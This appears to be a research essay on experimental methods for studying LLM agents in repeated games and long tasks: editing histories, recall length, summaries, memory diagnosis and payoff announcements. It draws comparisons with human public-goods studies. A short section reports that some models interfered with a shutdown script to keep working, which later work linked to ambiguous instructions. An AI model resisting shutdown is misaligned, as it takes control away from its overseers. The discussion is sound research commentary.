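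The same thing can happen in a game. In the earlier example, the partner defected alone in round 120, which left the agent with 357 points and the partner with 362. If a researcher changes that defection to cooperation but leaves the displayed scores unchanged, the scores conflict with the history, because 120 rounds of mutual cooperation would give each player 360. A live partner that still has the original transcript may also apologize for a defection that no longer appears in the agent's history.

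Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish the effect of the history an agent sees from the full effect of an earlier error. Editing the history while holding the environment fixed measures the first, given the environment's current state. Measuring the second requires restarting the run from before the error, or repairing the history and the environment together. The environment can account for a large share of the full effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, and 36.5 percent when they worked from the code their own earlier fixes had left.

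### Cooperation and recall in "The Memory Curse"

In a study of repeated games, Liu and colleagues edited the history that agents saw in several ways. Seven open models played against copies of themselves in four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put a point into a pool that grows by half before they share it equally. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, and cooperating means claiming 5. Both receive the lower claim, plus 2 for the player who made it and minus 2 for the other.

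Games lasted up to 500 rounds, and each combination of settings ran three times. The agents were told that there was a 99 percent chance of another round and that they should maximize their long-run total. The main variable was recall, with each agent seeing the results of the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, depending on the condition. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in five of the 28 combinations of model and game.

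| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

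Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations as declining. In all 18, agents cooperated 3 to 85 percentage points less with 80 rounds of recall than with 2. In the other 10, cooperation never fell by more than 1.3 points between those two recall lengths. Liu and colleagues describe these 10 as cooperating at least 95 percent of the time at every recall length, which slightly overstates the result, because several rarely cooperated with no recall and one dipped to 90.2 percent with ten rounds.

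Context length does not easily explain the first row of the table, because more than half of Llama-3.3-70B's decline came when the history grew by a single line, from one remembered round to two.

The rates are averages over whole games, so we can use them to compare agents with different amounts of recall, but not early and late rounds of the same run. If accumulating history causes the decline, an agent with 80 rounds of recall should become less cooperative over roughly the first 80 rounds, as its window fills. A plot of cooperation by round would show whether this happened.

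### Unequal memory, fine-tuning and reasoning

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues paired an agent that could see 2 rounds of history with a copy that could see 80. In the Trust Game, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated more in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. For Llama-4-Scout, the two rates were 32.3 and 4.2 percent. Both agents played the same rounds, so the difference is unlikely to come from the general course of the game. However, the short-memory agent was always Player 1, and the payoffs in this game differ by role, so repeating the games with the memories swapped would have been a useful check.

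In the public goods game, the effect of long-memory players on group cooperation varied by model. In groups of three GPT-OSS-20B players, cooperation was 47.4 percent when all three had short memories, 28.2 percent when one had a long memory, and 15.9 percent when two did. Liu and colleagues describe this as distrust spreading through the group. But Llama-4-Scout's mixed groups cooperated more than its short-memory groups, at 88.7 and 90.1 percent compared with 82.6 percent.

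They also tested whether attention to the future protects an agent by training Mistral-7B on 1,751 passages of reasoning from public goods games, chosen because they focused on later rounds. With 80 rounds of recall, the model's cooperation rose from 50.3 to 99.9 percent in the public goods game. It also rose in three games that weren't in the training data, from 85.3 to 100 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 34.8 to 100 percent in the Trust Game, and from 16.6 to 95.9 percent in the Traveler's Dilemma.

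The passages were chosen for their style of reasoning, regardless of the action that followed, but 98 percent of the forward-looking ones ended in cooperation, so the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate. Liu and colleagues answer that the trained model cooperated even in games with different action names. But in the prompts in their appendix, cooperation was called A0 in the public goods game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game. Only the Traveler's Dilemma tests cooperation under a different name. In that game, A0 is the least cooperative claim, and the trained model mostly chose A3, the most cooperative one.

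The model learned more than a label, but it could still have learned to cooperate unconditionally. Playing it against a partner that always defects would help settle this, because a player that takes future rounds into account should eventually stop cooperating with that partner. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and therefore the policy, so the experiment shows that a different policy can withstand a long history. This is weaker evidence about why the original policy didn't.

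With 80 rounds of recall, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9 percent of Trust Game rounds when it wrote out its reasoning first and in 100 percent when the prompt asked only for an action. Liu and colleagues highlight the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most. Across all 28 combinations of model and game at that recall length, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in 4 and the same in 7. In one of those 4, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation in the public goods game was 53 percent with reasoning and zero without.

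Reasoning may have made the models worse at handling a long record, or it may have made them take account of what their partners had done. Without it, some models gave nearly the same answer whatever the history contained. Gemma-3-12B always claimed 5 in the Traveler's Dilemma with 80 rounds of recall and almost never cooperated in the Trust Game. An agent like that can't respond to anything its partner does, including provocation.

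Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate in the public goods game was zero at every recall length except three rounds, where it was 79.2 percent, close to its 71 percent with reasoning. Several other models' rates also jump toward their with-reasoning rates at three rounds, so some of the three-round runs may have used the wrong prompt. The comparisons at 80 rounds don't depend on those runs.

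### Replacing 78 of 80 rounds

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of length by inventing part of the history in the Trust Game. They always showed the agents 80 rounds, but only the most recent ones were real. The rest showed both players cooperating and earning 10 points each. With 2 real rounds and 78 invented ones, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 6.9 to 97.4 percent. The effect shrank with more real rounds. With 40, cooperation averaged 31.6 percent and varied greatly between the three runs.

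Replacing the rounds changed how much the agent cooperated, even though the history stayed the same length. Length alone therefore did not cause the low cooperation, and Liu and colleagues are right that content matters. But the replacement both removed real defections and added evidence of cooperation. Comparing it with their ordinary two-round condition gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered.

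| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds only | 2 real rounds and 78 invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 50.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2 | 45.0 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 51.2 | 84.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 28.7 | 36.3 |

For Llama-3.3-70B, dropping the old rounds accounts for 44 points of the rise in cooperation, and adding the invented ones accounts for another 47. All five models cooperated more with the longer history, which showed a friendly partner, than with the short real one. At this scale, extra text did not reduce cooperation if it described a friendly partner.

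A variant in the Traveler's Dilemma supports the same conclusion. In some of its invented rounds both players made the lowest claim, and in others both made the highest, in proportions based on the real record. With 2 real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B made the highest claim 3.1 percent of the time after this mixed history and 41.8 percent after an entirely cooperative one. Llama-3.3-70B made the highest claim every time after both histories.

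The jump from 6.9 to 97.4 percent also overstates how much the edit changed any single decision. The agents kept playing each other, so one cooperative choice entered the real part of the record and encouraged the next. Suppose that each of two agents cooperates with probability 0.99 after a round of mutual cooperation, and with probability c after any other round. Mutual cooperation then breaks down about 2 percent of the time and returns with probability c², so in the long run it occupies a share of rounds equal to

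c² / (c² + 0.02)

The share rises from 33 percent to 82 percent as c rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so a modest increase in forgiveness can greatly change the course of a whole game. To measure the effect on one decision, the researcher would restore a single checkpoint and sample only the next move under each history.

### What the replacement leaves open

At least three explanations predict that an agent will defect after a page of defections and cooperate after a page of cooperation.

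The agent may be responding sensibly to its partner. If the partner has defected in most of the last 80 rounds, the partner will probably defect again. In the Trust Game, a player facing a defector gets 4 points by defecting and at most 2 by cooperating. An invented record of cooperation removes this reason to defect, so if the agent then changed its behavior, the change would be strategic.

The agent may be copying the pattern in its history, which lists each round in a fixed format with the name of each player's action. A model that continues patterns will tend to write A1, the name for defection, after dozens of lines containing A1, and A0 after 78 lines of A0.

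The agent may instead have formed a false belief about its partner from the long record, for instance by counting its own defections as the partner's. Replacing the record would remove what the agent misread, but it could also give the agent a new false belief, because the invented record shows the partner cooperating even in rounds where the partner actually defected.

Two examples in the appendix to Liu and colleagues' paper suggest that the answer may differ between models. In round 256 of a Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B wrote that it would keep defecting to secure 4 points a round because its opponent always defected. In round 500 of a public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning consisted of the previous line of the record, followed by the same action. The first example reads like a response to the partner and the second like copying, but we can't tell from two excerpts how often either happened.

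Swapping the agent's and partner's moves in the history would help to separate these explanations. The two players' records have to differ, because swapping them in a history of mutual defection changes nothing. For example, one version of an 80-round history could show 50 defections by the partner and 10 by the agent, and the other version could show the reverse.

| What the agent responds to | Partner defected 50 times, agent 10 | Partner defected 10 times, agent 50 |
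|---|---|---|
| The partner's conduct | Defects more | Defects less |
| Its own earlier moves | Defects less | Defects more |
| How often the action's name appears | Same in both | Same in both |

However, after 50 defections of its own, a strategic agent might expect retaliation and defect first. Telling the agent that its partner is a program that copies the agent's previous move would remove most of this uncertainty, but the researcher must then check that the agent still responds to the record at all.

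The researcher can also test for copying by changing what the action names mean partway through the game. The prompt could state that A1, which meant defection in all earlier rounds, now means cooperation, and that A0 now means defection. After a history full of A1, a copying agent would write A1 and cooperate, while an agent following a strategy of defection would write A0. Renaming the actions everywhere doesn't separate the two. If defection becomes K throughout the rules and the record, a model that copies the most common name will write K and still defect. An agent may also miss the change in meaning, so the researcher should first confirm, with a short history, that it can use the new labels correctly.

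The researcher can also reword the history to remove repetition while keeping every fact. For example, forty lines that each report mutual defection could become one sentence saying that both players defected in rounds 41 to 80, with neutral filler added to keep the length the same. If the agent then stops defecting, the repeated lines probably caused the defection. As with the short records described earlier, the researcher should try several wordings.

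To test whether the agent misread the record, the researcher can leave the history unchanged and add a correct tally, such as "your partner cooperated in 62 of the last 80 rounds". The tally adds no information for an agent that read the record correctly. If the agent's behavior changes sharply, it had probably miscounted or overlooked something, although a tally can also draw attention to a fact it already had.

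### Edits that shouldn't matter

These complications arise because a player has good reason to care about past defections. Any effect on the model's behavior is easier to interpret in tasks where the edited feature doesn't affect the right answer.

The running sums that Sinha and colleagues used are such a task. The researchers replaced the earlier answers in the history with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then compared accuracy at turn 100. The numbers to add at that turn and the number of turns in the history are the same in every condition, so if accuracy falls as the share of errors rises, the errors are causing the drop. This is *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

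The version with no errors in the history isolates the effect of length, and it produced the decline reported earlier. Adding errors made models that answered directly do even worse, including larger ones. A game can't provide such a clean comparison, because a sensible partner shouldn't ignore a defection.

Whether a sum is correct also doesn't depend on its source. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked models to check their own recorded reasoning on arithmetic and logic problems, after planting a mistake in it such as 5 × 16 = 96. In the other conditions, they presented the same mistake, byte for byte, as a message from the user, the output of a tool or an entry in the system's memory.

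The experiment covered nine models in 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside source significantly increased the rate at which the model named and rejected the mistake, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. In arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the mistake when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 86.7 percent of the time when the mistake also appeared in memory. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53.3 to 93.3 percent with the same change.

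The comparison changes more than the apparent source of the mistake. In the baseline condition, the mistake appears once, in the model's reasoning. The other conditions keep that copy and add a separate one. The repetition may draw the model's attention, whoever the second copy seems to come from. A closer control would present the second copy as the model's own thought. Chen and colleagues partly address this for one model by testing versions that put the claim in brackets or tags without assigning it to anyone. They attribute part of the improvement to this visible boundary and part to the source label.

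They also counted only explicit corrections. The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake, so the low baseline rates don't mean the mistake misled them. For an agent in a game, a researcher could move a claim such as "my partner has defected three times" from the agent's notes into the official record. The claim has to be one the agent can check, because the source matters for many other claims, and an agent may be right to give its partner's promise less weight than its own observation.

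### Diagnosing summaries and notes

Many agents work from a compacted summary or a set of notes, so the researcher also has to look for errors introduced between the original events and the text given to the model. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* tested for such errors by continuing runs from 590 points at which the software had compacted the history. The agents worked in AppWorld, the simulated world of phone and email apps described earlier. At each point, one set of continuations kept the latest stretch of raw history and the other replaced it with the new summary. There were 4,640 continuations in total, each up to five actions long.

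Agents with the summary made an average of 0.108 more errors or blocked requests on the first action, or about one extra for every nine continuations. They also repeated earlier requests more often, by 0.031 on the first action and by a larger amount on the second. The summaries were shorter than the text they replaced, so excessive length can't explain the harm. The comparison measures the effect of one more compaction, since the other version could already contain an older summary. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that nobody measured whether the rebuilt environments matched the originals.

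A related experiment in the study compared the agent's probabilities for its next action under each version with its probabilities given the full history. On a scale where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap, the difference was 0.149 when the version kept the latest events in full, 0.233 when it included them only in the summary, and 0.289 when it omitted them. Summarizing those events therefore preserved about 40 percent of the benefit of keeping them in full, (0.289 − 0.233) / (0.289 − 0.149).

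That figure doesn't show whether the summary left something out or the agent failed to use what it contained. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate these failures. Its test, AgingBench, gives an agent a series of conversations, typically 50, with periodic questions about facts from earlier ones. It then repeats each question with parts of the memory system replaced by an ideal substitute.

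| Condition | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Whatever its own memory system finds |
| Ideal retrieval | The relevant entries from its own stored memory |
| Ideal context | The relevant passages from the original conversations |

Suppose accuracy is 50 percent in the ordinary condition, 70 percent with ideal retrieval and 90 percent with ideal context. With ideal context, the agent has the original evidence in front of it, so the remaining 10 percent of failures are errors in using that evidence. The 20-point gap between ideal context and ideal retrieval comes from information the system failed to store properly. The 20-point gap between ideal retrieval and the ordinary condition comes from information it stored but didn't find.

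A system that stores the raw conversations and searches them lost no facts, but its accuracy on those facts fell by 37 points between the 8th session and the 50th, as similar facts accumulated. With GPT-4o mini, this system rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. A system that kept rewriting a summary had lost 88 percent of the facts by the last session with GPT-4o mini, and 56 percent with the newer GPT-6 Luna. A stronger model helped much more when it wrote the memory itself than when a search index chose what it saw.

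Zhu and colleagues present these figures as a diagnosis, not as an exact division of the causes. One reason for caution is that the ideal context is much shorter than the original conversations, which may make the evidence easier for an agent to find. Some of the gap may therefore reflect length rather than a fault in storage.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent might defect because it no longer has the message in which its partner explained a mistake. A researcher could first show the agent the relevant entry from its notes, then the original message. If it cooperates after seeing the entry, the note was adequate but the agent hadn't retrieved it. If it cooperates only after seeing the original message, the note was missing or misleading. If it defects in both cases, it may have misunderstood the message, or it may have understood it and decided not to forgive its partner. Unlike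 the questions in AgingBench, the decision whether to forgive has no correct answer.

### Whether models notice an altered history

All of these experiments depend on the model treating the edited history as real. If the model notices something wrong, it might become suspicious, conclude that it is being tested, or ignore the passage, and the researcher would then be measuring its reaction to tampering.

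Models can sometimes recognize text that isn't theirs. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models including GPT-4 could distinguish their own summaries from those of other models and people more often than chance. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic put an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Claude usually answered that it hadn't. When Lindsey also planted the corresponding concept in the model's internal activity before the reply, Claude was more likely to answer that it had. Some models can apparently compare their words with an internal trace of what they were about to produce, though Lindsey found this ability unreliable.

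Both studies asked the model directly about the text, but an agent that could answer such a question may never consider it while playing a game. An agent that doesn't mention a change may still have noticed it. The models tested by Chen and colleagues often worked around a planted error without mentioning it.

The risk that the agent notices an edit depends partly on the edit's format. The history that Liu and colleagues used lists only round numbers, action names and points, so it has no writing style to recognize. But 78 rounds of unbroken cooperation followed by two of defection could still look odd. There may have been a clearer clue early in a game, if the prompt correctly gave the current round as 10 above a list of 80 earlier rounds. Invented messages or reasoning are riskier than a list of moves because they also have to match the model's writing style.

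A researcher can test for these reactions with a sham edit, which rewrites the same passage without changing any fact. If the agent defects in 41 of 50 samples with the original history and in 40 of 50 with the sham, rewriting alone has little effect. If the sham brings defections down to 20, the researcher has to compare the factual edit against 20, not 41. But a sham can't reproduce how implausible a particular invented event is, so the researcher also has to check the content of the factual edit for contradictions.

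Using text the model wrote itself is safer still. If the agent cooperates at round 121 in 9 of 50 replays, each of those 9 contains a cooperative round with the agent's own reasoning and the partner's actual response. The researcher can continue from one of them instead of inventing that round. These replays may differ from the original in more than the one move, so the researcher loses some control over what changes. The method also works only for events that the agent and its partner sometimes produce. If the partner never apologizes in any replay, for example, the researcher has no authentic apology to use.

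## Changing the payoffs, the partner or the announced end

A researcher can also keep the history and change the consequences of the next move. They restore a late checkpoint, append a short notice and sample 50 moves. The notice might announce new payoffs, a new kind of partner or a different final round. An agent that weighs consequences should then change its behavior in a direction the researcher can predict. There is no reason to expect that change from an agent that is copying its earlier moves or has lost track of the game.

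### Three notices and their predictions

Suppose the notice says that each player gets a bonus of 3 points for cooperating. Against a partner who cooperates, cooperating then earns 6 points and defecting earns 5. Against a partner who defects, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. An agent playing to maximize its own points should therefore cooperate, even if it predicts that its partner will always defect. But an agent playing to outscore its partner may still defect, because a lone defector gets 5 points and its partner gets only 3. A bonus of 6 points removes that reason to defect, because the partner would then get 6. The Qwen agents that kept alternating in Harmony, where one action always pays more, would fail this test.

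A notice that the partner is now a program is useful only if it explains what the program does. Suppose that 50 rounds remain, the agent has just defected, and the program copies the agent's previous move. If the agent cooperates until the last round and then defects, it earns 0 points in the next round, 3 in each of the following 48 and 5 in the last, for a total of 149. If it always defects, it earns 50. Now suppose instead that the program will cooperate in every remaining round. The agent then earns 250 points if it always defects and 150 if it always cooperates. The two notices can be almost identical in length and wording, but the agent should respond to them with opposite moves. An agent that defects equally often after both is probably not using the information in them.

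To test whether an approaching end caused the defection, the researcher can replace the known final round with a chance of continuing. If the chance of another round is 90 percent and the partner would punish a defection forever, cooperating earns 30 points on average and defecting earns 14. With a 10 percent chance, cooperating earns 3.3 and defecting earns 5.1. The best checkpoint to restart from is round 121, just before the first defection. By round 150 the players may already have been punishing each other, and a longer game alone doesn't give them a reason to trust each other.

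The researcher should run the same test early in the game. Suppose the players knew that the game would end at round 125. The table shows hypothetical defection rates, in percent.

| Notice | Round 30 | Round 121, if the approaching end is the cause | Round 121, if length is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 82 | 82 |
| 90 percent chance of another round | 2 | 6 | 80 |
| Bonus for cooperating | 1 | 3 | 40 |

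In the last column, the bonus halves the defection rate even though length caused the defection. The notice about the end tests the cause better, because it removes the suspected reason for defecting and leaves the transcript's length almost unchanged.

### Kindness and confusion in people

Economists used this kind of test to find out why people contribute in public goods games and why their contributions fall. The restart experiment had made simple learning a less likely explanation for the decline. Later experiments removed the reasons to be generous and measured how much people still gave.

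Andreoni's *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995) used the same game as his restart experiment, with 60 tokens a round for ten rounds and groups of five that changed every round. In the Rank condition, players' cash depended only on how their earnings ranked in their group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Contributing nothing was still the best choice, but the total cash was now fixed, so players could no longer all gain by contributing. Andreoni attributed the remaining contributions to confusion.

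Players in the Rank condition also learned their rank, which might by itself have changed their behavior. Andreoni therefore added a condition called RegRank, in which players saw their rank but received their ordinary earnings. The table gives the percentage of tokens contributed.

| Condition | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 56.0 | 49.6 | 26.5 | 44.1 |
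| RegRank | 45.8 | 25.0 | 9.0 | 22.8 |
| Rank | 32.7 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 12.6 |

Andreoni did his main subtraction with the share of players who contributed anything, which was 72.25 percent in the Regular condition, 56.75 percent in RegRank and 25.5 percent in Rank. He counted the 25.5 points under Rank as confusion and the 31.25-point difference between RegRank and Rank as kindness. The other 15.5 points disappeared when players merely saw their rank, so they could be either. By these figures, averaged over the ten rounds, kindness accounts for at least 43 percent of decisions to contribute and confusion for at least 33 percent.

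He also suggested that contributions may fall because kind players become frustrated, rather than because players learn. The timing supports this for the later rounds. In the Rank condition, contributions fell by about 23 points between rounds 1 and 4, and by less than 5 between rounds 4 and 10. In the Regular condition, they fell by only 6 points in the first period and by 23 in the second. Most of the confusion that Rank could measure had gone before contributions in Regular fell much, so its disappearance can't easily explain the later decline.

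Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, objected that too much of Andreoni's result was ambiguous, because about 38 percent of decisions to contribute in rounds 6 to 10 could have come from either kindness or confusion. They also noted, as Andreoni had, that the design tends to overstate confusion, because ranking complicates the instructions and any remaining altruism counts as confusion.

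In Houser and Kurzban's own experiment, 20 students played in groups of four and 32 each played with three computers. Before each round, the students playing with computers saw the computers' total contribution, which was fixed in advance, and a reminder that their own choice wouldn't affect it. Contributing therefore cost these students money without helping another player. Students contributed 52.8 percent of their tokens with people and 28.6 percent with computers. The second figure is 54 percent of the first, and this is the share that Houser and Kurzban attributed to confusion.

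Contributions fell from 46 to 14 percent with computers and from 62 to 51 percent with people. Houser and Kurzban concluded that declining confusion could explain the whole decline with people. But subtracting the contributions with computers from those with people implies that the part due to social motives rose from 16 points to 37. People may have become kinder, or students may have understood the game sooner when they played with computers. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that the incentives may have been clearer with computers. If so, the subtraction understates confusion with people, especially in the later rounds, and can't show how fast that confusion declined.

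In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, a comment on that study, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) kept players confused by withholding the information they needed to understand the game. Learning in this state explained 41 percent of the change in contributions in a standard game, a figure the researchers treat as a lower bound. In a later version (2012), they conclude that cooperation and its decline aren't purely a product of confusion and learning.

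Public-goods experiments commonly sort players into types by how they respond to others' contributions. Many players contribute more when others do, and researchers often call them conditional cooperators who care about fairness. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments*, found the same types when people played with computers. Players who match a computer's contributions can't be doing so out of fairness to the computer, so the paper proposes that the types may reflect how well people understand how to maximise their income.

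*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* raises the objection that a game with computers may not be the same game, or that people may make decisions differently in it. Someone used to matching other people's generosity might do the same with a computer out of habit, even though they understand the payoffs.

All these subtractions assume that confusion is the same in the conditions being compared. Human studies usually compare different people, while a researcher studying a language model can give it both versions from the same checkpoint. This removes differences between players, but the new instructions may still be easier or harder to understand than the old ones.

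### Help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) applied a similar idea to language models. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. Sending information cost nothing, and the sender kept its copy. Every agent had instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

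Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. With automatic requests, the software asked for every missing piece and the agents decided whether to send each one. With automatic replies, the agents had to ask for what they needed, and the software always answered truthfully. In one further set of runs, a sender earned $1,000 for each piece it shared, while a completed task paid $10,000. In another, the researchers spelled out the best procedure without changing any payoffs. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the 204 that perfect play achieved.

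| Model | Ordinary | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Bonus for sharing | Explicit procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 49 | 31 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 60 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 67 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 80 | 81 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 7 | 10 |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when the software answered its requests and badly when it had to answer other agents' requests. The bonus raised its output by 191 percent. An agent fully committed to the group's revenue would already have had a reason to share, so this suggests that o3 was responding to its own earnings. The explicit procedure, which told agents to send what others requested, raised o3's output by 83 percent, so new text alone probably doesn't explain the bonus's whole effect.

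The explicit procedure helped GPT-5-mini and o3-mini more than the bonus did, so their improvement under the bonus is weak evidence that they had been withholding information for lack of a reward. They may instead have needed clearer directions.

Yadav and colleagues count o3-mini as a failure of cooperation because it scored only 17 percent with automatic requests, compared with 50 percent when it had to make the requests itself. If automation had only removed a burden, the score shouldn't have fallen. Messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3, and the share of completable tasks that o3-mini submitted fell from 95 to 61 percent. The volume of requests may have overwhelmed it. Its private notes contained language about withholding or bargaining only 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 39.3 percent for o3. Automatic requests may therefore test an agent's ability to handle a heavy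 load as well as its willingness to help.

Yadav and colleagues also ran games of 10 and 30 rounds. o3 achieved 15 percent of the maximum in the shortest games, 17 percent in the middle length and 25 percent in the longest. GPT-5-mini went from 66 percent to 37 and then 39, and DeepSeek-R1 went from 76 percent to 41 and then 68. The estimates for these models are imprecise, and the models show no common tendency to improve or decline as games get longer.

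The prompt also showed the total number of rounds, so an agent in a 30-round game was told from the start that it had longer to work with the others. The longer games therefore changed both the announced end and the amount of history. Comparing the first ten rounds of each version would isolate the effect of the announcement, because the histories would be equally long. Later rounds also become easier in one respect, because copies of the information spread through the group.

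### A reminder to think ahead

An announcement can change behavior without changing the payoffs, the partner or the end. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a one-sentence reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total over the whole game. The agents played 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas of known length against programs whose probability of cooperating depended on the previous round. Two of the programs were generous. The other two were extortionate, meaning that they cooperated just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the agent while taking a larger share of the payoff.

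Without the reminder, Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, and the reminder raised that difference to 80 points. The reminder had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B, whose difference was −12 points without it and −10 with it. Jung and colleagues' summary table shows a larger jump for reasoning models, from 29 points to 80, but the 29 is an average over three models and the 80 is for Qwen alone.

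Qwen's written reasoning suggests why the reminder helped. In one example, Qwen assumed that its partner would cooperate with probability p, calculated 3p points for cooperating and 4p + 1 for defecting, and chose to defect. The calculation is correct for a single round but ignores how defecting affects later rounds. The reminder gave Qwen no new facts, so the improvement suggests that Qwen could take later rounds into account but often didn't. Jung and colleagues compared the reminder only with a prompt that left it out, so they can't rule out that another sentence in the same place would also have helped.

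A larger difference between partners also doesn't always mean better play. The harsher extortionate program cooperates with probability 0.692 after mutual cooperation and 0.538 after it defects against a cooperating agent, but never after the agent defects. If the agent always cooperates, the program will cooperate about 64 percent of the time in the long run, and the agent will earn about 1.9 points a round, compared with 1 point if it always defects. An agent that knew the program and wanted points would therefore cooperate even with an extortionist, at least until the end was near. Qwen's cooperation with the extortionate programs collapsed with and without the reminder. That may have been a reasonable response to an unknown partner, or may have reflected a preference for punishing unfairness, but it didn't maximise points.

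### A final round that nobody announced

A researcher can also misjudge an agent by assuming that it knows something it wasn't told. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* withdrew its comparison with backward induction because the players didn't know that the game would end after 15 rounds. Their cooperation could have been a sensible response to a game that might continue. To test for backward induction, a researcher would have to announce the end in some games and not in others.

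The recorded moves also showed a false decline in cooperation, because the software recorded empty answers as defections. In 1,498 of its 1,920 decisions, Kimi K2 Thinking used up its limit of 1,024 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. Recorded cooperation fell to 76 percent, as it might if players were anticipating the end. Among real answers, cooperation was 94.5 percent in the first two rounds and still 89.5 percent in rounds 11 to 15. A payoff test on those records would also have been misleading, because empty answers would have counted as defections even if defecting no longer had the higher payoff.

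### Shutdown and conflicting instructions

Sometimes the researcher needs to clarify the task while keeping the consequences the same. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that some models interfered with a script that was about to shut them down before they had finished a series of problems. The models had been told both to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, and the instructions didn't make clear which took priority, so what looked like self-preservation may have been a result of the ambiguity.

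When researchers at Google DeepMind told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the resistance disappeared. If a strong preference for continuing to run had caused the resistance, the model would have had the same reason to resist after the clarification, because the script would still have shut it down. The result therefore favors ambiguous instructions as the explanation in that setting. It doesn't rule out a weaker preference for continuing to run that a clear instruction can override.

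### Controls for the announcement

An agent can weigh consequences and still fail one of these tests because it reasons badly. A model that calculates only one round ahead, as Qwen did, would respond to a bonus for cooperating but ignore a change in the number of rounds. Running the test at round 30 helps detect this, because if the agent already ignores the new end then, its failure later in the game doesn't show that it has deteriorated.

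A degraded agent may also pass this test. It may have lost track of the rules and the partner's conduct but still read the last line of its input, see that cooperation now earns a bonus, and cooperate. This shows that it can follow a prominent new instruction, but not that it was using the original payoffs when it began to defect. The researcher can make the test harder by putting the notice of the change with the rules at the top of the transcript and stating the round in which it takes effect. An agent that responds only when the notice is at the bottom may no longer be using the earlier text well.

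Rewording the rules can change a model's behavior substantially, even when the payoffs stay the same. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* also describes a game in which each player holds a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. In rounds where the model's number was 3 or lower, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8 percent of the time under the original instructions and 67 and 65 percent under two rewordings with the same payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58 to 59 percent of the time under all three. Only the original instructions used the word "bluff", and the rewordings displayed the allowed claims more prominently, so we don't know which difference mattered. If the researcher had changed the payoffs and the wording together, GPT-4o-mini might have seemed highly sensitive to incentives.

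As with a restart, the announcement itself may change behavior, by refreshing the agent's attention or interrupting a pattern. The control is an announcement that changes nothing in the game but appears in the same place, has about the same length and sounds equally official. One version can mention an irrelevant detail, such as where the software saves the results. Another can repeat the existing payoffs and state that they haven't changed. The table shows one hypothetical result at round 150.

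| Notice | Defections in 50 samples |
|---|---|
| None | 41 |
| Results will go to a new file | 38 |
| Payoffs repeated, unchanged | 35 |
| Payoffs repeated, with a bonus of 6 points for cooperating | 6 |

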